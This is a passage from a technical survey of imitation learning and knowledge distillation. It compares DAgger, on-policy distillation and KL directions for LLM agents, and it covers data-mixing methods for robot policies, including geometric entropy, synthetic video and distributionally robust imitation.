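*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* builds trajectories from both teacher and student actions. Before every turn, a random draw decides which model's action is executed. The teacher acts with probability $\beta$, which falls towards zero over the rounds of training. As in classical DAgger, the teacher labels every state, whichever model acts, and the student learns from those labels with the usual cloning loss.

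The student's mistakes enter the data quickly under this scheme. Even at $\beta=0.8$, the teacher writes all of the first ten turns in only about 11 per cent of runs, but it acts often enough to get many runs back on course.

The researchers trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 2,338 software issues, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in which a repair has to pass the project's tests. Only 466 of the issues ran on their system. The table shows the percentage of issues each student resolved.

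| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Cloning of successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation with reverse KL | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts each run, teacher finishes it | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat the strongest baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. With 466 tasks, each difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points if the two results are independent, so neither gain is conclusive by itself. DAgger also came first on 100 held-out issues from the training collection, beating on-policy distillation by 1 and 3 points.

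The course of training helps explain the gains. After 3,000 training examples, the smaller DAgger student resolved 20 per cent of a 100-issue subset, while the on-policy distillation student resolved 13 per cent. In on-policy distillation the student takes every step itself, and a weak student often gets stuck early, so much of the teacher's supervision goes to runs that are already failing.

Cloning, by contrast, did well early on, but its result on the same subset peaked at 20 per cent and then slipped to 19, while DAgger reached 26. The researchers also measured reverse KL on histories written by each student. For the cloned student, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, so further training on the teacher's histories eventually reduced fidelity on the student's own. For the DAgger student, it stayed near 0.10.

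### A controlled comparison on short answers

Piskorz and colleagues found much less benefit from student-written text. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into students with about a billion parameters, using medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They independently varied who wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, and trained three times with each combination.

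Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy setting reached 72 per cent accuracy and the best off-policy setting 73 per cent. The direction of KL mattered more. Accuracy with forward KL stayed between 71 and 73 per cent for both on-policy and off-policy text at every learning rate tested, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 per cent.

The gradients suggest why. Let $v$ be a possible next token. The derivative of each loss with respect to the student's score for $v$ (the logit, from which the model computes its probability) is

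$$\text{forward: }\;\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v),\qquad \text{reverse: }\;\pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-\text{reverse KL}\right].$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.001 where the teacher gives it 0.5. The derivative of forward KL is about −0.5 and that of reverse KL is about −0.007, so reverse KL does little to raise the probability of a token the student has almost ruled out. If the student instead gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the derivative of forward KL is about 0.5, while that of reverse KL is about 3.5 and grows without limit as the teacher's probability shrinks. Reverse KL mainly suppresses choices that the student makes and the teacher wouldn't, so it works best in states the student reaches.

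To test this, Piskorz and colleagues blended the two models' probabilities to produce text that ranged from very teacher-like to very student-like. Accuracy on three-number Countdown stayed above 80 per cent across the whole range with forward KL. With reverse KL and the lower learning rate, accuracy improved strongly as the text became more student-like.

Student-written text did help on harder puzzles. When the same students were given four numbers instead of three, those trained on more student-like text had 10 to 15 per cent higher accuracy, whichever direction of KL was used in training. This advantage did not reliably last through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

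### How both results can hold

In the software experiment, too, training on histories written entirely by the student helped the smaller model little. On-policy distillation beat cloning by only 0.5 points for the 4B student and 2.8 for the 8B one. DAgger improved on this further, but it changed two things at once. It used both teacher and student to write the histories, and it replaced reverse KL with the cloning loss. The cloning loss is equivalent to forward KL as a training objective, and forward KL was the more dependable choice in the controlled study. The software experiment did not test the cloning loss on purely student-written histories, a condition that would have separated the effects of the two changes.

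The tasks also differ greatly in length. The teachers' answers in the main controlled experiments averaged between 94 and 135 tokens, and nothing in the environment reacted to them. A software agent works over many turns, and one bad edit changes the output of every later test. When Piskorz and colleagues used mathematics problems with answers of about 622 tokens, on-policy distillation with reverse KL did best at the lower learning rate. They ran each condition only once, so they treat this result as suggestive.

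The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training tasks. The near-tie at 72 and 73 per cent was on familiar kinds of question, but student-written text helped when the puzzles became harder. SWE-bench Verified comes from a different collection than the training issues, so doing well on it may have required the same kind of generalization, though the evidence is mixed. For the 4B student, DAgger's lead over cloning was larger on SWE-bench Verified (4.4 points) than on held-out issues from the training collection (2 points), but for the 8B student it was slightly smaller (6.4 points against 7).

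### Teacher labels on long student-written histories

DAgger assumes that the teacher knows what to do in the states the student reaches. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student's text gets longer. They call this *supervision fidelity decay*, using "fidelity" to mean the reliability of the teacher's guidance rather than the student's agreement with the teacher.

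Their main evidence is a handoff experiment. A student with 1.5 billion parameters began answering problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. After a certain number of tokens, a teacher with 32 billion parameters took over and finished the answer. The researchers fitted a curve to the teacher's accuracy, once for text from the original student and once for text from the student after on-policy distillation. These values come from the fitted curves:

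| Student tokens before the handoff | Teacher's accuracy, original student | Teacher's accuracy, trained student |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 14,000 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Training thus made the student's long histories harder for the teacher to continue successfully. The teacher's highest next-token probability, a measure of its confidence, fell along with its accuracy. This probability stayed considerably higher on text the teacher had written itself, which suggests that length alone did not cause the drop. Some of the fall in accuracy may reflect harder problems, since students rarely write 14,000 tokens on easy ones.

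An uncertain teacher gives a weak training signal. If it assigns one token a probability of 90 per cent and another 1 per cent, their log probabilities differ by 4.5. If it assigns them 12 and 8 per cent, the difference is only 0.4, so the loss barely distinguishes the better choice from the worse one. Liu and colleagues argue that the remaining signal reinforces the student's existing habits. That seems doubtful, because minimizing reverse KL to a completely undecided teacher would push the student towards random choices, though the signal would be useless in either case.

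#### Longer training texts and the lookahead remedy

If the teacher's guidance gets worse as an answer gets longer, raising the length limit in training should eventually stop helping. Liu and colleagues trained the small student with four limits. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over three years of AIME, for ordinary on-policy distillation and for their remedy, Lookahead Group Reward.

| Longest answer in training | On-policy distillation | With lookahead |
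|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| 9,000 | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 16,000 | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| 39,000 | 35.1% | 39.3% |

Without lookahead, accuracy rose slightly, levelled off and then fell. The changes are small for a test of about 90 problems, so the handoff experiment is better evidence of the decay than this curve.

The remedy is meant to steer the student towards histories in which the teacher can still help. Where the student is uncertain, the software adds each of the student's eight most probable next tokens to the text in turn and records how certain the teacher would be about the token after that. The student is then rewarded for choosing tokens that leave the teacher more certain than the alternatives would.

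Lookahead raised average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks by 1.61 points for the 1.5B student and 2.57 points for a 7B student. With the longest limit, the largest gain was 4.92 points, for the smaller student on the 2026 AIME problems. With the 3,000-token limit, lookahead lowered accuracy, as the table shows. Too large a reward can also do harm. At ten times the normal weight, the student learned to write repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problem.

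The choice of KL direction is also less clear for long answers. When Liu and colleagues used forward KL on student-written text, accuracy fell towards zero after about 50 updates and did not recover. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), however, forward KL on student-written answers to science questions scored higher than reverse KL at most checkpoints. The tasks and implementations differ, so an engineer should try both directions on text of the intended length.

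An agent's history can cause similar problems. In *State-OPD* (2026), a study of distillation for agents that act over many turns, the measured gap between student and teacher shrank at later turns. When the researchers removed the student's earlier reasoning from the history, the trend reversed, even though the student's responses were identical. The teacher had apparently been following the student's reasoning. High agreement late in a run may therefore be a poor measure of how well the student has learned. *State-OPD* gives the teacher the state of the interaction, while the student still works from the full history.

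### Separating the history from the current action

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested all four combinations of who writes the interaction history and who writes the beginning of the current action. Each combination has a two-letter name, with T for teacher and S for student, and the history's writer comes first. In ST, the student's turns lead up to the current state and the teacher writes the whole action. In SS, the student also writes the action, and the teacher provides next-token probabilities at each point along it. The teacher supplies the training targets in every combination.

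The teacher and student started as the same model, but the teacher received written guidance on strategies and common mistakes for each type of task. The four test environments were ToolQA (answering questions with data tools), OfficeBench (office software), ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives success rates for a 14-billion-parameter student trained with forward KL.

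| Training text | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| TT | 84.9% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| ST | 85.2% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| TS | 84.3% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| SS | 79.1% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 67.9% |

Across three models and four environments, ST had the highest success rate in ten of twelve cases and trailed TT by 0.6 points in the other two. SS came last in all twelve. The results with reverse KL were much the same.

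This offers another explanation for the software results. Ordinary on-policy distillation is SS, but in DAgger the teacher writes the whole action, as in ST and TT, and this may account for part of DAgger's advantage.

#### Recovery from the student's mistakes

Gao and colleagues also tested recovery directly. They collected 300 histories in which the untrained 14B model had made errors, 100 each from ToolQA, ALFWorld and WebShop, and had all four trained students continue from them. The ST student corrected the error most often and completed the most tasks. The TT and TS students completed about as many tasks as the SS student, although they had clearly beaten it when starting tasks from the beginning.

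The training data help to explain the ST student's advantage. Another language model assessed the histories for the 14B model and found an uncorrected error in 83 per cent of the ST histories and 14 per cent of the TT ones. In ST, the teacher identified 81 per cent of these errors and responded suitably to 84 per cent of those it identified. About 56 in every 100 ST training examples therefore show a correction, compared with about 11 in TT. In about 26 of every 100 ST examples, the teacher missed or mishandled the error, so even the best combination contains many doubtful labels.

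SS contains the same kinds of history, but the teacher has to continue an action that the student has begun. On histories with uncorrected errors, 84 per cent of the teacher's actions were appropriate when it wrote the whole action, 76 per cent when it had to continue from the student's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it also had to keep the first half of the student's command. For example, if the student has begun a command to delete the wrong file, the most sensible next token may still complete a bad command.

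SS students went on to repeat failed actions most often, in 20 per cent of assessed runs for the 14B model, compared with 7 per cent for ST. (A sentence in the paper credits SS with fewer repeated failures, but its table shows the opposite.)

#### Mixing the combinations

SS was still useful as part of a mixture. For the 14B student, an equal mixture of all four combinations beat ST alone by 0.5 to 3.3 points with the same total amount of training. Equal mixtures of just TT and SS, or just ST and TS, did worse. All three mixtures contain the same proportions of student-written histories and student-written action beginnings, so the result depends on how histories and beginnings are paired, not only on the overall amount of on-policy data.

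Raising the combined share of ST and TS from half to three quarters added a further 0.1 to 1.9 points. Favouring ST within that share worked better.

These results may not carry over fully to a larger teacher from another model family. The student and teacher were nearly the same model, so the student's text was probably more like the teacher's own than it would be with most teachers.

### Old and new student text

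Student-written text gets out of date as the student changes. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) found that whether fresh text works better depends on how long the answers can be. A student with 0.6 billion parameters learned mathematics from a 4-billion-parameter teacher, using text the student wrote either during training or before it. Fresh text gave about 1 point higher accuracy when answers could have up to 16,000 tokens, but the old text gave 4.4 points higher accuracy when the limit was 32,000.

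The student seems to have stopped visiting its early states before it had learned what the teacher would do there. After 40 updates on fresh text, 99 per cent of the sampled passages from its original answers had become less likely, but reverse KL on them had fallen only from 0.77 to 0.45. Another 20 updates on the old text brought accuracy at the longer limit to 29.4 per cent, against 26.5 per cent for another 20 on fresh text. In a separate comparison, training on fresh text before old text gave 30.6 per cent, against 27.2 per cent for the reverse order.

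Returning to states from a poor early student helped here, which complicates the concern that such states can dominate the data in classical DAgger. Length may be part of the reason, because the early answers averaged 759 tokens and those from the student after 40 updates averaged 8,171. Liu and colleagues' argument implies that the teacher's guidance should be more reliable on the shorter answers. Each answer was a single text, so it is uncertain whether an agent that exchanges many turns with an environment would also benefit.

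### A schedule

Training can begin mostly with teacher-written histories. Gao and colleagues put about 80 per cent of the TT data into the first half of training. At the midpoint, the student was 8.7 to 13.2 points ahead of one trained on a constant mixture, but by the end its lead was only 0.7 to 2.0 points. Holding back most of the SS data until the second half slowed the start but produced a final gain of 2.0 to 2.9 points. Combining the two schedules gave the best final result in all three environments they tested.

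The engineer can then add student turns gradually, with the teacher writing each label from its first token. Turn-by-turn mixing does this, and it works with a teacher that returns only text, since the cloning loss doesn't need the teacher's probabilities. The engineer can also replay most of a successful run and let the student finish it, a method that *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) adopts from earlier work. The student writes only the last few turns at first, and more as training continues. Histories early in training then contain few student errors, so the teacher should be able to label them well.

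Some teacher-written runs are worth keeping throughout training if the agent has to be consistent. *ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of distilling a 32-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter agent for customer-service tasks. The two on-policy methods succeeded more often on single attempts, but the student cloned from successful teacher runs completed the largest share of tasks on all four of four attempts, at 19.2 per cent.

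The engineer should check the teacher's labels before adding longer student-written histories. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a suitable test for mathematics problems. The researchers cut the student's answers at various points and had the teacher and the student each write 16 continuations from every cut. The teacher's success rate from a given cut is the best a student could achieve by copying the teacher from that point on.

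For a software agent, the engineer could save the state of the project after turns 5, 15 and 30 in each of 50 student runs, then let both the teacher and the student continue from each saved state. Suppose the teacher succeeds in 60, 45 and 20 per cent of cases and the student in 30, 25 and 18 per cent. The teacher's labels are valuable at turns 5 and 15, but copying it at turn 30 would gain little. The engineer should compare the two models at the same turn, because tasks still unfinished at turn 30 tend to be the hard ones. A success rate estimated from sixteen continuations of a single history can have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the engineer should use the average over many histories to decide.

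Where the teacher is no better than the student, the engineer can stop collecting labels at that length or hand control to the teacher earlier in the run. The engineer can also judge individual turns. *LookAheadOPD* (2026) takes the turns where student and teacher choose different actions, follows each choice for a few steps, and weights the teacher's supervision by comparing how much progress each choice makes. The engineer needs to repeat the check as training proceeds, because a length limit chosen at the start may later be too high. In the handoff experiment, the teacher's accuracy after 14,000 tokens was about 17 points lower on the trained student's text than on the original student's.

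## Setting the amount and weight of varied data

Once an engineer has ordinary demonstrations and some more varied ones, such as mountain drives, recoveries or artificially altered recordings, they must decide how much each kind should count in training. In the one-number example, the best mixing share depended on whether the goal was a low average error or a low worst-case error. Most teams want something in between, and will give up a limited amount of performance in ordinary conditions to improve it in unusual ones.

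### A limit on the loss in familiar conditions

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write this preference as a constrained problem. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\lambda^{*}=\arg\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]}\;P_{\text{changed}}(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{familiar}}(\lambda)\ge P_{\text{familiar}}(0)-\varepsilon.$$

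Here $\lambda$ is the mixing share, $P$ is the performance of a student trained at that share, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss in familiar conditions that the engineer will accept. The baseline is a student trained on no varied data.

Here are invented success rates for the steering student at five mixing shares.

| Mixing share | Success on familiar roads | Success on unfamiliar roads |
|---|---|---|
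| 0% | 96% | 52% |
| 10% | 96% | 66% |
| 25% | 94% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 79% |
| 75% | 81% | 74% |

If the engineer permits no loss on familiar roads, the best share of varied data is 10 per cent, which gives 66 per cent success on unfamiliar roads. If the engineer permits a loss of two to five points, the best share is 25 per cent, and success on unfamiliar roads rises to 75 per cent. With a limit of six points, a share of 50 per cent becomes acceptable and raises that success to 79 per cent. A higher limit doesn't change the choice, because a share of 75 per cent does worse on both kinds of road.

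The table also shows that giving up the first two points on familiar roads gains nine points on unfamiliar ones, while giving up the next four gains only four more. An engineer who had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to six points might reconsider.

The engineer can instead maximize average success over all the drives the student will make. The best share in the table is then 10 per cent if 10 per cent of those drives are on unfamiliar roads, and 25 per cent if 30 per cent are. This works well when the engineer knows how often each condition will occur and a failure is about equally serious in both. The constrained version needs neither assumption, but someone has to justify the choice of $\varepsilon$.

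A tight limit also requires a lot of testing. Measuring the difference between success rates of 96 and 94 per cent with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 950 independent drives at each share. With 100 drives each, the standard error is about three points, and the engineer could easily accept a share that breaks the limit or reject one that meets it.

Weighting the existing drives also changes the share. With 1,000 ordinary drives and 100 mountain drives, counting each mountain drive 3.3 times raises the mountain share from 9 to 25 per cent. But the student still sees only 100 different mountain drives, so it may do worse on new mountain roads than a student trained on 333 different mountain drives, even though the mountain share is the same.

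Each row of such a table needs its own training runs, and the last column needs tests in changed conditions, which may be expensive or not exist yet. So researchers have looked for properties of the data that predict the outcome before training.

### Varied states and consistent actions

A varied demonstration may show the student a new state or a new response to a state already in the data. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) point out that earlier work mostly tried to maximize the variety of states and neglected the consistency of the teacher's actions. They judge a data set by how closely the states the trained student visits match those the teacher visits, and they name two properties that affect this match.

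*Action divergence* is the gap between the student's and the teacher's actions in a given state. An inconsistent teacher makes it larger, because the student has to learn a spread of actions from a few examples. *Transition diversity* is how much the next state varies after the same action in the same state, for instance because of gusts of wind. It is narrower than variety of states in general, because a teacher can also reach varied states by acting erratically, which makes its actions harder to learn.

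The importance of the first property follows from a bound. If $d_S$ and $d_T$ are the distributions of states that student and teacher visit in episodes of $H$ steps, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(d_S,d_T)\;\le\;\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_S^{t}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s),\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $d_S^t$ is the distribution of the student's state at step $t$. In a 100-step episode, a disagreement at the first step counts 100 times as much as one at the last, because it can affect every later state. The average is over the student's own states, which is a reason to want varied states in the data. But any gain from them can disappear if they come with less consistent actions.

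Belkhale and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to a scripted teacher in two ways. In one version, the noise disturbed the system after the teacher had acted, so the recordings kept the teacher's intended actions. In the other, the noise changed the teacher's actions, and the recordings contained the noisy ones. The researchers matched the amounts of noise so that both versions produced the same spread of states. The two tasks were steering a point around an obstacle and placing a square nut on a peg with a robot arm.

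Noise in the system generally improved the student, although too much of it reduced success on the nut task. Noise in the teacher's actions was only moderately worse than system noise when the data were plentiful (1,000 episodes for the obstacle and 200 for the nut). With 10 and 50 episodes, it was much worse, because the random errors in the labels don't average out over so few examples. DART records the intended actions, so it adds varied states with little loss of consistency.

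Consistency is harder to measure in recordings of people. Belkhale and colleagues grouped nearby states in existing data sets and calculated how much the actions varied within each group. For the nut task, the data set with the lowest variance (0.061) produced a student that succeeded 2 per cent of the time, while a data set from proficient operators, with a variance of 0.073, produced one that succeeded 58 per cent of the time. The proficient set was twice as large, and its episodes were less than half as long. The researchers noticed that the operators behind the worst data set grasped the nut in different places, and suspect a measure based on single steps misses this kind of inconsistency. State variety didn't track success in these data sets either.

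### How much the teacher's movements should vary

A measure based on whole movements might do better. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measure how much the shape of a robot arm's path varies between demonstrations. They use only the parts of each demonstration in which the arm moves freely, such as reaching for a cube, and leave out grasping and insertion, where contact dictates the path. They process each path as follows:

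1. Place 50 points at equal distances along the path, which removes differences in speed.
2. Move the path so that it ends at the origin, and rotate it to match the orientation of the target object.
3. Divide by the straight-line distance from start to finish, so that long and short reaches of the same shape look the same.

Each path is now a list of 150 numbers. The next step is to find the independent patterns in which these lists vary, and the variance $v_j$ of each pattern. With $p_j=v_j/\sum_k v_k$, the measure is

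$$H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln\sum_j v_j,\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big).$$

The quantity $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of patterns. It is 1 if all the variation follows one pattern and 2 if it divides equally between two. Doubling either $d_{\text{eff}}$ or the total variance adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to $H_G$.

A set of straight reaches towards objects all over a table has low geometric entropy, because the reaches have the same shape. Geometric entropy measures only the variety in how the teacher moves, so it cannot show how many objects, positions or rooms the data should include.

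Luo and colleagues controlled this variety by generating demonstrations in simulation with a motion planner. The arm had to pass through a point on a circle above its target before reaching it. They varied the circle's radius and either kept the point's direction fixed or chose it at random for each demonstration. These are some of the resulting values for stacking one cube on another.

| Radius of the circle | Direction | $H_G$ |
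|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.90 |
| 0.05 | Random | 3.18 |
| 0.05 | Fixed | 2.91 |
| 0.10 | Random | 3.67 |
| 0.10 | Fixed | 3.00 |

A long detour that was the same every time raised the measure only slightly. This is desirable because a student can learn a detour if the teacher always takes it.

Luo and colleagues then trained students from scratch on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. They used Diffusion Policy, a method that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers and can represent several alternative movements. Success often rose and then fell as geometric entropy increased. They attribute the rise to better coverage and the fall to ambiguity. The student receives no signal for which direction to approach from, so it may choose a bad one for the situation or blend two approaches into a movement that fails near contact.

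Success peaked at lower variety as the number of demonstrations grew. A large data set already covers many starting positions, so extra variety in the paths adds less coverage, but the ambiguity remains. In an easier task, inserting a peg into a hole from the side, success was near its maximum with a moderate amount of data. Extra variety then helped little, and success dropped more sharply after the peak.

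The researchers also fine-tuned π0.5, a model that the company Physical Intelligence had already trained on a large amount of robot data. Its success on cube stacking fell almost steadily as the variety in the fine-tuning data increased. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned enough ways to approach an object, so new ones mainly conflicted with its earlier training.

Three tasks on a real robot arm gave similar results. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety. Success at stacking cubes peaked at a geometric entropy of about 3.3, while success at putting a toy panda in a basket and at opening a drawer fell as variety increased. The location of the peak is approximate, because there were only five levels and 40 test episodes per level for each of three training runs.

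Luo and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the best level of variety falls as the student's "task mastery" rises. They suggest estimating mastery by training a student on demonstrations with little variety and measuring its success rate. They don't give a success rate above which variety stops helping, so an engineer still needs to run a pilot with two or three levels of variety. The measure of variety requires no training and settles after 50 to 100 demonstrations. An engineer can use it to detect, for example, that a new operator has introduced a second way of approaching the object.

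The experiments tested students on the tasks they had trained for, with positions varied in the usual way. The best level of variety might be higher under a larger change, such as a heavier cube or a worn joint.

### Mixing real and synthetic video

Synthetic video can change the appearance of a scene without changing the teacher's movements. A student that sees demonstrations only on a white table may learn to rely on features of the table that happen to accompany an action, and may fail on a wooden one. Tong and colleagues used a generative model to change the lighting, backgrounds and textures in recordings of a two-armed robot. Their software edits the first frame of one camera's video according to a written prompt, then generates the rest for all cameras, following the outlines in the original. The movements stay roughly the same, so the recorded actions remain usable as labels.

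They wanted to find a good ratio of real to synthetic video without training a policy for each one, since every training run took about 50 hours on eight high-end processors. Their method, CIFT (Coherent Information Fidelity Tuning), uses "information fidelity" to mean how well the learning signals from real and synthetic data agree, which is different from agreement between student and teacher. It estimates this from the images alone. A pretrained image network converts each frame into a list of features $f$, and the software finds the direction $w$ along which the features vary most. The proxy is a signal-to-noise ratio,

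$$\mathrm{SNR}(\lambda)=\frac{\big|\text{mean of }f^{\top}w\big|}{\text{standard deviation of }f^{\top}w}.$$

As the share of synthetic video grows, the ratio may rise, then fall to a minimum that Tong and colleagues call the "decoherence point". CIFT chooses whichever share below that point gives the highest ratio.

To check this choice, they trained policies to fold clothes with six different mixes and measured the squared error of the predicted actions on held-out videos. Their Robustness Score combines the errors $E$ in familiar and changed visual conditions:

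$$\mathrm{RS}(\lambda)=100\cdot\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{E_{\text{changed}}(\lambda)}{E_{\text{changed}}(0)}\Big)\cdot\frac{E_{\text{familiar}}(0)}{E_{\text{familiar}}(\lambda)}.$$

The first factor measures what proportion of the error in changed conditions the synthetic video removes. The second lowers the score if the error in familiar conditions rises.

| Real : synthetic | SNR | Error, changed | Error, familiar | Robustness Score |
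|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 0.142 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| 100 : 100 (CIFT's choice) | 0.217 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 56.4 |
| 100 : 200 | 0.164 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 60.3 |
| 100 : 300 | 0.010 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 | 36.6 |
| 100 : 400 | 0.059 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 | 53.9 |
| 100 : 500 | 0.145 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 41.5 |

With equal amounts of real and synthetic video, the error in changed conditions fell by almost 99 per cent. The error in familiar conditions rose by about 70 per cent, and by at least 60 per cent in every other mix. An engineer who allowed the familiar error to rise by at most half would have had to reject every mix, although Tong and colleagues describe familiar performance as relatively stable. The score sets no such limit. Doubling the familiar error always halves the score, however much familiar performance matters in a given application.

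Success on the robot shows a different pattern. The researchers compared policies trained with and without synthetic video, using the π0 model (a predecessor of π0.5) and Diffusion Policy. The last two columns average results across changes in lighting, distracting objects, background and table texture.

| Policy and task | Familiar, real video only | Familiar, mixed | Changed, real video only | Changed, mixed |
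|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, picking up a toy | 40% | 70% | 19% | 76% |
| π0, folding clothes | 60% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy | 55% | 70% | 0% | 79% |

Tong and colleagues report a gain of over 54 per cent in changed conditions, and the averages here correspond to gains of between 52.5 and 79 percentage points. Success in familiar conditions also rose in all three cases, although each of those figures comes from only 20 trials. A limit on lost task success would therefore have allowed the mix that a limit on action error ruled out. Engineers need to decide whether the limit applies to task success or action error before they use it to reject data.

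#### What the proxy does not establish

The robot experiments are good evidence that this kind of synthetic video helps. They are much weaker evidence that the signal-to-noise ratio gives the right amount, because the only comparison was with no synthetic video. A different mix of real and synthetic video might have worked as well or better.

The six mixes provide little support either. Among the five that include synthetic video, the correlation between the proxy and the Robustness Score is 0.62, which could easily arise by chance with so few points. The 100 to 400 mix had a very low ratio of 0.059 but scored nearly as well as CIFT's choice. The 100 to 500 mix had a higher ratio of 0.145 but scored 12 points lower than the 100 to 400 mix.

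The toy-picking data are a more serious problem for the published rule. The ratio was 0.294 with no synthetic video, 0.198 with equal amounts, and lower still in all the other mixes. Following the rule literally would mean using no synthetic video for this task. Yet policies trained without it succeeded in 19 per cent and 0 per cent of trials in changed conditions, against 76 and 79 per cent for those trained with it.

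The definition of the proxy may explain these failures. For folding clothes, the standard deviation stayed between 5.0 and 5.6 in all six mixes, so nearly all the change in the ratio came from the mean. Tong and colleagues show that the mean can fall to zero when the real and synthetic features lie on opposite sides of zero. This can happen even when the two kinds of video don't teach conflicting actions, because the proxy doesn't use the actions, and shuffling every label in the data set would leave its value unchanged.

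The mix of 100 to 300 had both the lowest ratio and a large error in changed conditions, so it may be reasonable to use the proxy as a warning that a mix is worth checking. To choose the share, an engineer would still need to train on two or three mixes and compare task success.

### Preparing for the worst plausible case

Instead of choosing one mixing share in advance, an engineer can specify a set of conditions the student might meet and train it to do as well as possible in the worst of them. This approach is called *distributionally robust* imitation. Its objective is

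$$\min_{\pi_S}\;\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_m}\big[\ell(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s),\pi_T(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of plausible ways for the environment to respond to actions, and $d_m$ is the distribution of states the teacher would visit under $m \in \mathcal{M}$. The inner step finds the $m$ under which the student imitates the teacher worst, and the outer step improves the student under that $m$.

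The size of the set determines how cautious the student becomes. Suppose the engineer of the one-number student expects rare environments to make up 10 per cent of deployment but allows for an error of up to $\rho$ in either direction. The worst case is then a rare share of $0.1+\rho$, and the best output equals that share, capped at 0.5.

| Radius $\rho$ | Robust output | Error if the rare share is 10% | Worst error in the set | Worst error if the output stays at 0.1 |
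|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

A radius of 0.1 provides a little protection and only slightly raises the error in the conditions the engineer expects. A radius of 0.4 provides much more protection but nearly triples the error in those conditions. In this example, choosing the radius amounts to choosing a mixing share, except that the engineer states how wrong they think the forecast might be and the optimization computes the weights.

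#### Reweighting recordings from one environment

Agrawal and colleagues apply this idea when all the recordings come from one environment and the student cannot practise. Their method, BE-DROIL, gives more weight to recorded steps that the student imitates badly and that might become more common if the physics changed. A *balance equation* keeps the weights realistic. For example, the method can't put a large weight on a skidding car without also weighting the states from which the teacher would enter the skid. With a radius of zero, the objective reduces to ordinary imitation with this balance condition.

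The radius is hard to derive from physical knowledge. Suppose a change in the environment alters the distribution of the next state by at most $\rho'$ at each step, measured by *total variation*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the distribution of recorded steps then changes by at most

$$\rho=\frac{\rho'}{1-\gamma},$$

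where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value in their experiments, a change of 0.001 per step gives a radius of 0.1. A change of 0.01 gives a radius of 1, which is the largest possible distance and so rules nothing out. Even a modest uncertainty about each step can therefore produce a set too large to be useful, and in practice engineers have to tune the radius.

The experiments changed properties such as gravity, joint stiffness and motor strength in four simulated walking and running robots. BE-DROIL kept more of its reward than cloning under most of the changes. It generally did better than an earlier robust method without the balance condition, but on one robot, HalfCheetah, its reward fell more steeply when joint damping and friction increased. The earlier method used a radius tuned separately for each robot, from 0.2 to 0.6, whereas BE-DROIL used settings tuned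 on a single robot. In preliminary tests, small changes to the radius and learning rate removed most of the gap. This suggests that the radius matters, but Agrawal and colleagues did not vary it systematically.

Reweighting can't supply states that the recordings lack, whatever the radius. The labels also stay the same, so the method relies on the teacher's usual action still being right after the change. A driver would brake earlier on ice than on dry tarmac, and recordings from dry roads don't show this however the engineer weights them.

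#### A separate layer for changes in the environment

Another way to avoid an overcautious student is to deal with changed physics outside it. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, divide the gap between the teacher's ideal path and the path of the real system into two parts:

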